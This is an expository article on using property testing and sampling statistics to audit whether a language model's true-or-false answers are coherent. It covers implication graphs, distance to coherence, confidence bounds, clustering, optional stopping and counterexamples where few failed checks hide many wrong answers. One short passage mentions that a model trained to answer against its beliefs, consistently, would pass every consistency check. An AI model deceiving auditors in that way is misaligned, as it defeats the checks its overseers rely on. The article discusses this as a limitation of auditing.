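# How many sampled consistency checks show that a model's beliefs are nearly coherent

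## Beliefs as a huge table of answers, and what it means to test one

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies what a randomised procedure can determine about a very large object by examining a small part of it. Here, the object is the set of answers that a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) gives when asked whether statements are true. Many people call these answers the model's beliefs. Beliefs should fit together, so a model that accepts "this animal is a blackbird" should also accept "this animal is a bird". A consistency check tests whether the model's answers about related statements conflict. It is easy to run thousands of these checks, but harder to say what they prove about the model's answers to questions that were not asked.

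To turn that into a mathematical question, we fix a finite collection of N statements. The answer function maps each statement to the model's answer, which is either true or false or, in a richer version, a probability. This function amounts to a table with N rows, which nobody ever writes out. Goldreich (2016) remarks in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* that the functions computer programs compute "do not appear in explicit form in reality". The program defines them implicitly, and an observer learns an entry only by running the program.

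N grows quickly. Putting ten thousand nouns into the pattern "every A is a B" gives about 100 million statements, and an auditor collecting a thousand answers a second would need 28 hours to get through them. A pattern with three slots for nouns gives about a trillion statements, which would take 32 years. Ordinary sentences have even more slots, so an auditor testing anything as broad as a model's general knowledge has to use a sample.

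### Arrows between statements

An implication pair is two statements of which the first logically implies the second. For example, "this animal is a blackbird" implies "this animal is a bird", which implies "this animal has wings" if we grant that all birds have wings. The implication graph has a point for each statement and an arrow from it to each statement it is known to imply. With just the two implications above, the graph has two arrows. Its closure adds an arrow for every implication that follows by chaining others. Here that adds a third arrow, from "this animal is a blackbird" to "this animal has wings".

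A violated pair is an implication pair whose first statement the model accepts and whose second it rejects. If implications are the only rules, an answer function is coherent exactly when it has no violated pair. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, this means that the value never drops along an arrow. A function with this property is called monotone. *Monotonicity testing over general poset domains* (Fischer, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2002) studies how to test monotonicity on arbitrary graphs of this kind, and its theorems apply directly to yes-or-no answers.

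The extra arrows of the closure do not change which answer functions are coherent. If a model accepts "blackbird" and rejects "wings", it violates one of the two original arrows, whatever it answers about "bird". But someone who reads only a few answers may never ask about "bird". They then need the closure's direct arrow from "blackbird" to "wings" to see that the other two answers contradict each other.

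The distance to coherence measures how incoherent a table is. It is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for every rule to hold. Suppose the animal really is a blackbird, and the model answers true, false, false. The closure then has two violated pairs, but a single change repairs both, so the distance is one third. The only single change that works is to turn the first answer, which is correct, into false, and this leaves a coherent table with no correct answers.

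### What a tester promises

No sample can establish that a huge table is exactly coherent. One wrong answer in a million can make it incoherent, and a procedure that reads a thousand answers will usually miss that one. Goldreich proves a similar limit for a simpler question, whether more than half the bits in a long string are ones. The proof compares random strings that have the smallest possible majority of ones with random strings that have exactly half ones. A procedure that reads 1,000 bits out of a million accepts the two kinds with probabilities that differ by at most 0.001, however it picks the bits. A modest random sample is enough if the procedure only has to distinguish strings that have a majority of ones from strings that are far from having a majority, and the size of that sample does not depend on the length of the string.

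Property testing makes the same concession everywhere. The auditor picks a small share, written ε (the Greek letter epsilon). An answer function is ε-far if its distance to coherence is at least ε. A tester is a randomised procedure that reads some of the answers and then accepts or rejects, under two conditions:

- if the answer function is coherent, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3;
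- if the answer function is ε-far, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

For everything in between, either verdict is allowed. With a million statements and ε set at 5%, a tester has to accept a table that needs no changes and reject one that needs 50,000 or more. A table that needs 49,999 changes may get either verdict, and so may a table that needs one. (Sources differ on the boundary case. Fischer and colleagues count a distance of exactly ε as far, whereas Goldreich (2017), in *Introduction to Property Testing*, does not, and warns readers about the difference. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

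The probabilities in the definition come from the tester's random choices and do not describe the model. The two conditions must hold for every possible answer function. An acceptance means only that the tester would accept a table that is far from coherent at most one time in three, which is different from the table being coherent with probability 2/3.

An error of 1/3 is a convention, and repeating the test reduces it. If we run the tester several times with fresh randomness and take the majority verdict, the chance of error falls exponentially in the number of runs. Five runs reduce an error of 1/3 to about 21%. If the tester never rejects a coherent table, a single rejection proves that the table is incoherent. Five runs then accept a table that is far from coherent with probability at most 1/243.

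Testers of this second kind have one-sided error, meaning they never reject a coherent table. Such a tester can therefore reject only if the answers it has read fit no coherent table. For implications, Fischer and colleagues show that any set of answers with no violated pairs in the closure extends to a coherent table. Each rejection therefore comes with a specific violated pair, which is useful to an auditor because anyone who doubts the verdict can put the same two questions to the model again. Not every property can be tested this way with few queries. In the majority problem, a few bits can't rule out a majority, and a one-sided tester has to read at least half the string.

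We measure a tester by its query complexity, which is the number of queries, or questions put to the model, that it needs for a given N and ε. Asking all N questions always works, but the aim is a query complexity that grows much more slowly than N or, ideally, does not grow with N at all.

The number of queries a test needs depends on how the auditor can choose them. An adaptive tester chooses later queries based on earlier answers. Once the model has accepted "blackbird", for example, the tester may ask about "bird" and skip the pairs about fish. A non-adaptive tester fixes its list beforehand. A fixed list can always replace an adaptive test by including every question that test might have asked, but replacing ten adaptive yes-or-no questions this way may take as many as 1,023 fixed ones. A log of answers to randomly chosen statements is even less useful, because few of those statements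 will be linked by implication. Suppose that each of a million statements has arrows to or from ten others. A random log of 1,000 answers will contain about five implication pairs, while an auditor who can choose the statements can check 500 pairs with the same number of queries.

Goldreich says that whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the application, and lists cases in which it is. In one, reading the whole object is infeasible, as it is for any large collection of statements. In another, an object close to having the property is nearly as good as one that has it. That seems fair for a model that answers trivia, but much less so for one that answers questions about drug doses, where a few contradictions could do harm.

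### Where the idea came from

The field grew out of a practical worry about software. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) asks how anyone can know that a program computes the function it is supposed to compute. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found an answer for linear functions, those for which f(x) + f(y) always equals f(x + y). Their test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third. Goldreich gives the guarantee: if a share δ of the program's outputs would have to change to make it linear, one check fails with probability at least δ/2 or about one sixth, whichever is smaller. If that share is 10%, each check fails with probability at least 5%, so 22 checks, or 66 runs of the program, catch the problem with probability above 2/3, regardless of the number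 of possible inputs.

Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan then identified why such a test works, in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). Many properties can be described locally, meaning that a function has the property if and only if every small group of its values obeys some rule. The description is robust if any function far from having the property breaks the rule in a sizeable share of the groups. When it is robust, checking randomly sampled groups is enough to test for the property. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron made this a general subject in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*. They allowed adaptive queries and two-sided error, and applied it to graphs, for example to test whether a graph can be coloured with k colours. Monotonicity became one of the standard problems, and *Boolean function monotonicity testing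 requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) nearly settled how many queries it takes to test in the most studied case.

Implication pairs are a local description of coherence in this sense, with groups of two. How much a sample of checks can tell us about a model's coherence depends on whether this description is robust, and how robust it is.

### Coherence without the truth

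The linearity test is convenient because it never compares the program's output with the right answer, but for the same reason it can't detect some errors. A program that is meant to multiply by seven but multiplies by three passes every check, even though it is wrong on every input except zero.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that measuring a model's accuracy requires settled, unambiguous facts to compare its answers against. That excludes much of philosophy and economics and nearly everything about the future, which are often the subjects where people most want to know what a model believes. Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if it is divisible by four, then it is even. A model that accepts "divisible by four" and rejects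 "even" has therefore given at least one false answer.

The point extends from one pair to the whole table. If the implications really hold, the true answers form a coherent table. The model's table is at least as far from the true one as it is from the nearest coherent one, so the share of false answers is at least the distance to coherence. An auditor who shows that a table is 5%-far from coherent has shown that at least 5% of its answers are false, but not which ones.

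The inequality holds in only one direction. A model that rejects every statement has no violated pairs, because a violation requires accepting the first statement in a pair. But if every statement in the collection is true, all the model's answers are wrong. Requiring the model to accept either a statement or its negation, but not both, would rule out this table of answers. It would not rule out a table of false answers that are consistent with each other.

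### Whether the answers are beliefs

Some philosophers would object to the word "belief" here. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a state inside a model is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output. They doubt that stable beliefs can be inferred from a model's behaviour alone, and would rather look for them in its internal activity. They also think coherence alone is too weak to identify belief. A model could be tracking the sentences that most Westerners believe, for example, and those might also pass many consistency checks.

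Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether a model has any obligation to be coherent. In its first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. That text contradicts itself, so a model that contradicts itself may be predicting the text correctly. They call a model with only this training arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. They think these standards do apply once developers train the model further to be truthful, because contradictory answers cannot all be true. Even then, they concede, it is hard to tell whether a given contradiction is a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of the training text.

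Both objections seem to me to be about how to interpret an audit's result; neither touches the mathematics.

A tester needs a table with one fixed entry per statement, and a fixed way of eliciting answers provides one. Hofweber and colleagues offer a suitable rule. The tester asks "Is it the case that p?", takes the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and to "no" as its next word, and divides the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest going to evasions, the result is 0.75. A tester who wants true-or-false answers can count anything above one half as true.

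The rule must give the same entry every time the tester reads it, whatever the tester asked before, because the theorems assume this. A chatbot that picks its words at random or remembers the previous question violates that assumption. Reading the probabilities directly fixes the first problem, and starting a new conversation for each query fixes the second.

An auditor who takes this route gets a verdict that covers only the answers to one form of question, and wording can matter a lot. Probes are small programs meant to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the accuracy of probes trained by other researchers fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on a set of common facts once the set included negated sentences. A probe's readings also form a table with one entry per statement, so the same tests apply to them.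 Changing the probe, like changing the question, produces a different table. Part of the remedy is to add rewordings to the collection as separate statements, with arrows in both directions between sentences that mean the same thing.

Lying is harder to deal with. Hofweber and colleagues say that their rule captures only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that has learned to give answers that contradict its beliefs. If such a model's answers were consistent with one another, it would pass every consistency check.

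## What a run of passed random checks proves about the failure rate

In the simplest audit, the auditor fixes a sampling rule, such as picking an implication pair uniformly at random from the collection. The auditor then draws m pairs and asks the model about both statements in each. The failure rate, v, is the probability that a pair drawn by this rule is violated. This rate is unknown, but a run with no failures puts an upper limit on it.

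If the failure rate is v, one random check passes with probability 1 − v, and m independent checks all pass with probability (1 − v)^m. An auditor who accepts a probability δ of being fooled can rule out a failure rate of v after m passed checks if (1 − v)^m ≤ δ, that is, if m is at least ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − v)). For small v, the denominator is close to v, so about ln(1/δ)/v checks are enough.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so m passes exclude any failure rate above roughly 3/m. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Excluding a failure rate of 1% takes 299 passes, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. None of the published series of keyhole operations he looked at reported a blood vessel injury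 that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the figures were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

Like a tester's 2/3, the 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate is 1% or more, a clean run of 299 happens at most one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the arithmetic for tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output, and the same arithmetic applies to consistency checks. If the rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, it takes a clean run of 458 trials to shift the odds tenfold towards 0.5%. If it must be either 0.1% or 0.05%, it takes 4,602 to shift them as far towards 0.05%.

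Kaur also tabulates how often a flawed model gets through with a clean record:

| True failure rate | 520 checks | 2,100 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Excluding very small failure rates by sampling alone takes too many checks to be practical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that excluding a one-in-a-billion rate takes about three billion clean runs. It also describes proving most cases safe by other means and sampling only the rest, which takes fewer runs. An auditor could do this if nine tenths of the sampling rule's weight fell on a set of pairs small enough to check in full. Once all of those pairs have passed, excluding an overall failure rate of 0.1% only requires excluding a rate of 1% in the remaining tenth, which takes 299 random checks instead of 2,995.

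### When some checks fail

One violated pair proves that the table is incoherent, so after a failure only the failure rate remains unknown. The standard way to bound that rate is the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a run would have probability δ of producing no more failures than the auditor saw.

Suppose 3 of 1,000 sampled checks fail. If the true failure rate were 0.77%, a sample of 1,000 would contain three or fewer failures about 5% of the time, so 0.77% is the upper limit at 95% confidence, more than twice the observed 0.3%. For a two-sided interval, the auditor splits the 5% equally between the two ends and gets 0.06% to 0.87%.

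A more familiar method takes the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for benchmark scores, where it usually works well, but it works badly for rare failures. Here it gives a range from −0.04% to 0.64%, with an impossible lower end and an upper end that is too low. After a run with no failures, it gives a standard error of zero, so the range shrinks to exactly 0% even if the run had only 20 checks. The exact method also has a weakness. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its lower limit is always zero when there are no failures. A clean run therefore never rules out perfect coherence, however many rare contradictions the table contains.

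An auditor who expects a few failures can allow for them by running more checks. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence takes 299 checks if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is, 628 if two are and 773 if three are. The auditor has to choose one of these plans before starting, for reasons explained below.

### Estimating the rate to within two points

An auditor who wants an estimate with a margin of error can use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires no assumption about v. In the two-sided form given in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025), the observed share of failures in m checks differs from the true share by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²). For t = 0.02 and a probability of at most 0.05, the auditor needs m = ln(40)/0.0008, which rounds up to 4,612 checks. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples the number, to 18,445.

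This takes many checks because the inequality has to cover the worst case, a failure rate near one half. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is small when failures are rare. If the auditor knew that the rate was about 1%, 306 checks would guarantee the same margin of two percentage points. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) gives a version that uses a variance estimated from the sample, so the auditor doesn't have to know it. But a margin of two points is too wide to describe a rate near 1% well, so the exact binomial limits are more useful for a model that rarely contradicts itself.

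### Why N does not appear

None of these formulas depends on the number of statements, N, or the number of implication pairs. If a share v of the pairs is violated, a random draw fails with probability v whether there are a thousand pairs or a trillion, so the chance that all m draws pass depends only on v and m.

Strictly, this holds when the auditor may draw the same pair twice. Without repeats, the number of checks needed depends on the number of pairs, but it is never higher than with repeats. Bardenet and Maillard restate a result by Robert Serfling under which m checks drawn without repeats from M pairs count as m / (1 − (m − 1)/M) checks drawn with repeats. The 4,612 checks needed for a two-point margin fall to 4,590 if there are a million pairs, and to about 3,160 if there are ten thousand.

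The number of contradictions that a given rate allows does grow with the size of the collection. At a rate just under 0.1%, a collection of 100 million pairs contains almost 100,000 violated pairs.

### Many pairs from one base question

The derivation multiplied m probabilities together, which is legitimate only if the draws are independent. It does not matter whether the pairs are related in content. With a fixed table, the only randomness is in the auditor's choices, so two pairs about birds are independent if the auditor drew each of them afresh. (Answers that vary between runs add randomness of their own.)

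Checks are not independent when one draw produces several of them. Auditors often write a base question and generate many pairs from it by changing names or wording, and a model that gets one of these pairs right will probably get the others right. The usual correction divides the number of checks by the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of pairs per base question and ρ is the correlation between results for pairs from the same question. Kaur's example has 25 pairs per question and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. The 3,000 passes then count as about 880 independent passes, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. If all the pairs from a question always pass or fail together, the 3,000 passes count as 120, and the limit is 2.5%.

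Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points before allowing for the grouping and 1.34 after, about three times as large. Cutting a standard error to a third takes about nine times as much data. On MGSM, which includes each maths problem in several languages, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large.

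Miller uses a cluster-robust standard error, which includes the covariance between results in the same group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes Korn and Graubard's method, which estimates the effective number of checks from the data and uses it in the ordinary interval formulas. Kaur objects to using the exact binomial limits this way, because they assume a whole number of independent trials, and prefers to model the correlation directly. The adjusted limits are indeed not exact, but they are still much better than limits that ignore the groups.

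When every check passes, the data-driven corrections don't work, because identical results carry no information about correlation. Miller's clustered formula gives zero again, and the effective number of checks becomes zero divided by zero. A cruder method that still works is to count each base question as one check, which fails if any of its pairs fails. If the auditor drew the base questions independently and took equally many pairs from each, 120 clean base questions exclude a failure rate of 2.5% among the pairs, whatever the correlation. Better still, the auditor can take one pair from each base question and use the remaining queries on new base questions.

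### Changing the rule along the way

The failure rate depends on the rule for sampling pairs, so the auditor must fix that rule before seeing any answers. An auditor who inspects the failures afterward may be tempted to find reasons to exclude them. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the auditor excludes half the failures, replacing those pairs with fresh draws. A run of 299 checks then shows no failures about 22% of the time instead of 5%. Some pairs have wrong labels and should be removed, but only by someone who has not seen the model's answers. Publishing the program that generates the pairs, along with its random seed, lets others confirm that no other pairs were removed.

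An evaluator can legitimately use earlier results to choose later checks. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) study an evaluator who keeps picking the benchmark questions that seem most informative. The evaluator records the probability with which the procedure picked each question and uses it to reweight the result, so that questions with a high chance of being picked don't count for too much. The guarantee still holds as long as every question has some chance of being picked, but the estimate can take a long time to settle if some of those chances are tiny. In their experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the more sophisticated rules.

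### Stopping when the result looks good

The plans that exclude a 1% failure rate with 299, 473, 628 or 773 checks are each sound if the auditor commits to one in advance. An auditor might instead start with 299 checks, extend to 473 after one failure, then to 628, then to 773, and report success as soon as any plan's condition holds. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes this procedure 10.7% of the time, more than double the 5% each plan allows.

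Checking the results more often raises the error rate. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that someone who stops the first time an ordinary test reaches significance can have an error rate of 100%, given unlimited data. Readers can't easily correct for this because, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes, articles rarely mention how the researchers decided to stop.

The remedy is a sequential test, which remains valid however often the auditor looks at the results. In one version, the auditor tests whether the failure rate is 1% or more by starting with a score of 1 and multiplying it by 0.999/0.99 after each pass and by 0.1 after each failure. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1, which equals 1, and at any higher rate it is less than 1. Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*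 (2026) uses for the same purpose, then implies that if the true rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the score does reach 20, the auditor can stop and conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the failure rate is below 1%.

Sequential testing requires moderately more checks. A clean run needs 332 passes to reach 20, instead of 299, and a run with one failure needs 587 checks instead of 473. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no real effect and tested each one after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the sequential version kept the rate below 5%. If an audit also has grouped pairs, the methods in the paper on clustered outcomes handle both the grouping and the repeated testing, although some of their guarantees hold only approximately,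 in large samples.

If a developer retrains a language model after a failed check, the earlier passes came from a different answer function, so the simplest safe course is to restart the count. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) deals with a similar case, in which a program's faults must be removed as soon as testing reveals them.

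### Switching between types of check

Suppose an auditor has 20 types of check, such as implications between animals, dates or places. Each type has a true failure rate of 1%, and the auditor runs 299 independent checks of each. The chance that at least one type passes every check is 64%. Reporting that type alone, with its 95% confidence, would be badly misleading. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye.

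The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 types, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and excluding a 1% failure rate takes 597 clean checks per type, about twice as many as before. The auditor then has 95% confidence that all 20 rates are below 1%, even if the types are related. The auditor has to list the types in advance. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes setting such a split in advance for software that reads financial documents and must meet several separate error limits before it may work unsupervised.

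### The rate belongs to the sampling rule

Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only to checks drawn the way the auditor drew them. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain English into a formal language for engineering designs. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper claims a success rate of at least 99.51% only for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models, not for arbitrary English.

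Kaur shows how much two sampling rules can differ. If all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples and users almost always visit, the test can find no failures even though nearly every use fails. In a milder case, a belief audit might cover a model that contradicts itself on every pair of questions about drug interactions and nowhere else. If those pairs make up 0.5% of the total, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a report can correctly say it is below 1%, but a pharmacist checking the model's answers on drug interactions would find a contradiction in every pair.

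The failure rate can also change with the sampling rule, even when the statements and answers stay the same. In the earlier blackbird example, the model answers true, false, false. If an auditor samples uniformly from the two original arrows, the failure rate is one half. If the auditor samples uniformly from the closure, where two of the three arrows are violated, the rate is two thirds. The distance to coherence is one third under either rule, and inferring that distance from a failure rate requires a separate argument.

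## Why few failed checks can hide many wrong answers

A limit on the failure rate caps the number of bad pairs, but an auditor usually wants to know how many answers are bad, and the two numbers can differ greatly.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 statements of the form "the city will have more than k thousand people", one for each whole number k from 1 to 1,000. Each statement after the first implies the one before it, since a city with more than 700,000 people also has more than 699,000. This gives 999 neighbouring pairs. Suppose the model denies the first 500 statements and accepts the last 500. It then denies that the city will have more than 1,000 people but accepts that it will have more than a million.

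The model fails the check on only one neighbouring pair, where it accepts "more than 501 thousand" but rejects "more than 500 thousand". In every other pair it gives both statements the same answer, so the failure rate is about 0.1%.

Yet half of the 1,000 answers must change to make them coherent. We can pair "more than 501 thousand" with "more than 1 thousand", 502 with 2, and so on up to 1,000 with 500. In each of these 500 pairs, the model accepts the higher number and rejects the lower one, so at least one of the two answers must change. No statement appears in two pairs, so at least 500 answers must change in total. Accepting the lower 500 statements would make all the answers coherent with exactly 500 changes, so the distance to coherence is one half.

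At least half the answers are therefore false, whatever the population turns out to be. If it is 500,500, all 1,000 answers are false, yet 998 of the 999 neighbouring checks still pass. A model would give exactly these answers if it expected 500,500 people but made the single mistake of reading "more than" as "fewer than".

An auditor who draws neighbouring pairs at random needs 2,992 checks for a 95% chance of finding the bad one, though reading the whole table would take only 1,000 queries. An auditor who stops after 299 checks has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report a failure rate below 1%.

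Contradictions are much easier to find when pairs are drawn from the closure, which has an arrow from every higher number to every lower one, 499,500 in all. Each of the 500 accepted statements conflicts with each of the 500 rejected ones, so 250,000 pairs are violated, just over half. Five random pairs have a 97% chance of including a contradiction. If the ladder had a million statements in the same pattern, five pairs would still be enough, but checking random neighbours would take about three million draws.

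### Counting the answers that have to change

In the ladder, it was easy to see which answers had to change. Fischer and colleagues prove that, for any implication graph, the number of answers that have to change equals the size of the smallest set of statements that contains at least one member of every violated pair in the closure. Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cover.

One half of the proof shows that a repair of the table can't be smaller than the smallest cover. If a repair left both answers in a violated pair unchanged, the pair would still be violated. So every repair changes at least one answer in each violated pair, which means the changed statements form a cover.

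The other half shows that changing only the answers to statements in a cover is always enough. If we erase the answers to the statements in any cover, the remaining answers contain no violated pair, because every violated pair includes a statement in the cover. We then accept each erased statement if some remaining accepted statement implies it, and reject it otherwise.

The completed table is coherent. Suppose it accepts a statement v, and v implies w. Then v either kept its answer or follows from an accepted statement that kept its answer, so w follows from a remaining accepted statement. If w is one of the erased statements, the rule accepts it. If w kept its answer, that answer must be "true", since otherwise the remaining answers would contain a violated pair.

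*Sublinear algorithms for graphs* (Seshadhri and Gray, 2017) uses the same filling-in argument. Fischer and colleagues fill in one statement at a time, giving each the highest value found among the statements that imply it, so the proof also works for probabilities.

The proof chains implications together, so it needs the closure. Without the closure, the rule gives the wrong number. In the ladder, the statement "more than 501 thousand" belongs to the only violated neighbouring pair, so the smallest cover of the neighbouring pairs has one member. But changing that one answer doesn't repair the table, because rejecting 501 contradicts accepting 502, and accepting 501 contradicts rejecting 500. With 501 erased, only the closure's direct arrow from 502 to 500 shows that those two answers conflict, as with "blackbird" and "wings" earlier.

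The same rule explains how a single wrong answer can cause a high failure rate. Suppose a collection has 999 statements of the form "this city has more than 100,000 people", each about a different city, plus the statement "some city has more than 100,000 people". A model that accepts the 999 and rejects the last one fails every possible check. But the last statement is in every violated pair, so changing that one answer repairs the table, and the distance is 0.1%.

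### Contradictions that share no statement

The ladder contained 500 violated pairs, no two of which shared a statement, and it needed the same number of changes. This always happens with true-or-false answers. Fischer and colleagues prove that if such a table is ε-far from coherent, its closure contains at least εN violated pairs, no two of which share a statement.

A weaker version is easy to prove. Suppose we pick violated pairs one at a time, never reusing a statement, until none are left to pick. Every violated pair then contains at least one statement from the chosen pairs, because otherwise we could have picked it too. The statements in the chosen pairs therefore form a cover, which must have at least εN members. Each pair contributes two members, so there are at least εN/2 pairs.

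To get rid of the factor of two, say that two statements clash if they form a violated pair in the closure. Let A be the largest set of statements in which no two clash. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Every violated pair has at least one statement outside A, so the statements outside A form a cover. By the covering rule, there are at least εN of them.
2. A theorem by R. P. Dilworth about partial orders says that the whole collection can be divided into as many groups as A has members, with all the statements in a group clashing with one another. The theorem applies because the second statement of a violated pair is always rejected, so it can't be the first statement of another.
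3. A clash always involves one accepted and one rejected statement. Among any three statements, two have the same answer, so no group has more than two members. If N statements fill |A| groups of one or two, then N − |A| groups must have two. These are the violated pairs, and by the first step there are at least εN of them.

In the ladder, A could be the 500 accepted statements, which leaves 500 groups of two.

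This result also requires the closure, since the ladder's neighbouring arrows include only one violated pair. It holds only when the answers are true or false. If a model gives three statements in a chain the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, all three pairs clash and two of the probabilities must change, but any two of the clashing pairs share a statement. With probabilities, only the weaker version's εN/2 pairs are guaranteed.

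### When random closure pairs work, and when they fail

The number of disjoint violated pairs gives a lower bound on the failure rate. If the closure has M pairs, a pair chosen at random is violated with probability at least εN/M. This bound is less useful when M is large relative to εN.

If the closure is sparse, a table that is far from coherent must violate a larger share of its pairs. Suppose each of a million statements has closure arrows to or from ten others, which makes five million pairs. A table that is 5%-far from coherent then has at least 50,000 violated pairs, or 1% of the total. If 299 sampled checks all pass, they rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, and therefore also a distance of 5% or more.

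A ladder has far more pairs, about N²/2, so the same calculation gives a lower bound near zero. But a different argument shows that few failed checks can't hide many wrong answers on a ladder. Among the rejected statements in εN disjoint violated pairs, the weakest is the one that all the others imply. Every accepted statement in these pairs implies its own partner, and so implies the weakest statement too, which therefore appears in at least εN violated pairs. Repeating the argument without that statement gives at least εN − 1 more, then εN − 2, and so on. The total is about ε²N²/2, so at least a share ε² of all closure pairs is violated. At a distance of 10%, that share is at least 1%, so 299 clean checks again rule out that distance, however long the ladder is.

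Fischer and colleagues extend this to collections in which at most w statements can be picked without any of them implying another. The floor is then roughly ε²/w, which stays useful when w is small, as it would be for questions about the populations of a few cities.

A low rate of failed checks can hide many wrong answers when some statements are linked by many implications and others by few. Suppose a model coherently answers a ladder of 800 statements about a city, each implying the next. Now add "this animal is a blackbird" and "this animal is a bird" for each of 100 animals, and suppose the model accepts the first and rejects the second every time. These 100 violated pairs share no statements, so at least 100 of the 1,000 answers must change to make the set coherent, a distance of 10%. But the ladder contributes 319,600 closure pairs, all of which pass. A random closure pair is therefore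 violated with probability 1 in 3,197, and finding a contradiction with 95% probability takes almost 9,600 checks.

It gets worse as the collection grows. With the proportions unchanged and N statements in total, the violated pairs number N/10 and the closure pairs about 0.32N², so the failure rate is about 0.3/N, even though the distance stays at 10%. At a million statements, the auditor would need about 9.6 million random checks, many more than the queries it takes to read the whole table. (Comparing all the answers with one another, instead of checking separate pairs, brings the number of queries down to the order of √N.)

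In this example the auditor could sample the animals and the city separately, but that is not always possible. Fischer and colleagues construct graphs of premises and conclusions whose arrows can be divided into many sets of disjoint pairs. Within each set, no arrow leads from the premise of one pair to the conclusion of another.

One way to plant contradictions in such a graph is to accept the premises and reject the conclusions of one set, then reject every other premise and accept every other conclusion. Any arrow outside that set passes because it starts at a rejected premise or ends at an accepted conclusion. In the paper's construction, each set has about N/6 pairs, which keeps the distance near one sixth. The number of sets grows without limit as the graph grows, so the failure rate falls towards zero. All the pairs look alike and any set could contain the contradictions, so the auditor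 has no reason to sample one part of the graph more than another.

### Robust sets of checks

The neighbouring pairs of the ladder characterise coherence, meaning that the table is coherent if and only if all 999 pass. But they are not robust in the sense that Rubinfeld and Sudan defined in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*. In a robust set, every ε-far table fails at least a sizeable share ρ of the checks. If the auditor knows ρ, any evidence that the failure rate is below ρ is also evidence that the distance is below ε. For the ladder's neighbouring pairs and a distance of one half, ρ is only 1/999, and it shrinks as the ladder gets longer.

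*Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests* (Goldreich, 2016) includes an exercise with a similar failure for polynomials. The simplest case is testing whether a function is a straight line. The inputs are the hours on a clock with a prime number of hours, say about a million, so counting past the last hour returns to the start. A natural check is to pick a random input r and test whether the function's values at r, r + 1 and r + 2 lie on a line. If the check passes for every r, the function is a straight line.

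Suppose the function follows one line on the first half of the clock and a different line on the second half. Almost half its values would have to change for it to follow a single line, but a check can fail only if its three points straddle one of the two places where the function switches lines. At most four starting points give such a check, so the failure rate is at most about four in a million.

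Choosing the spacing s at random as well, and testing r, r + s and r + 2s, fixes this problem. Each check still reads three values and applies the same rule. By Goldreich's theorem, each check now fails with probability at least 1/18 for this function, so 53 checks are enough to find a failure with 95% probability, while checks of consecutive points could require about 750,000.

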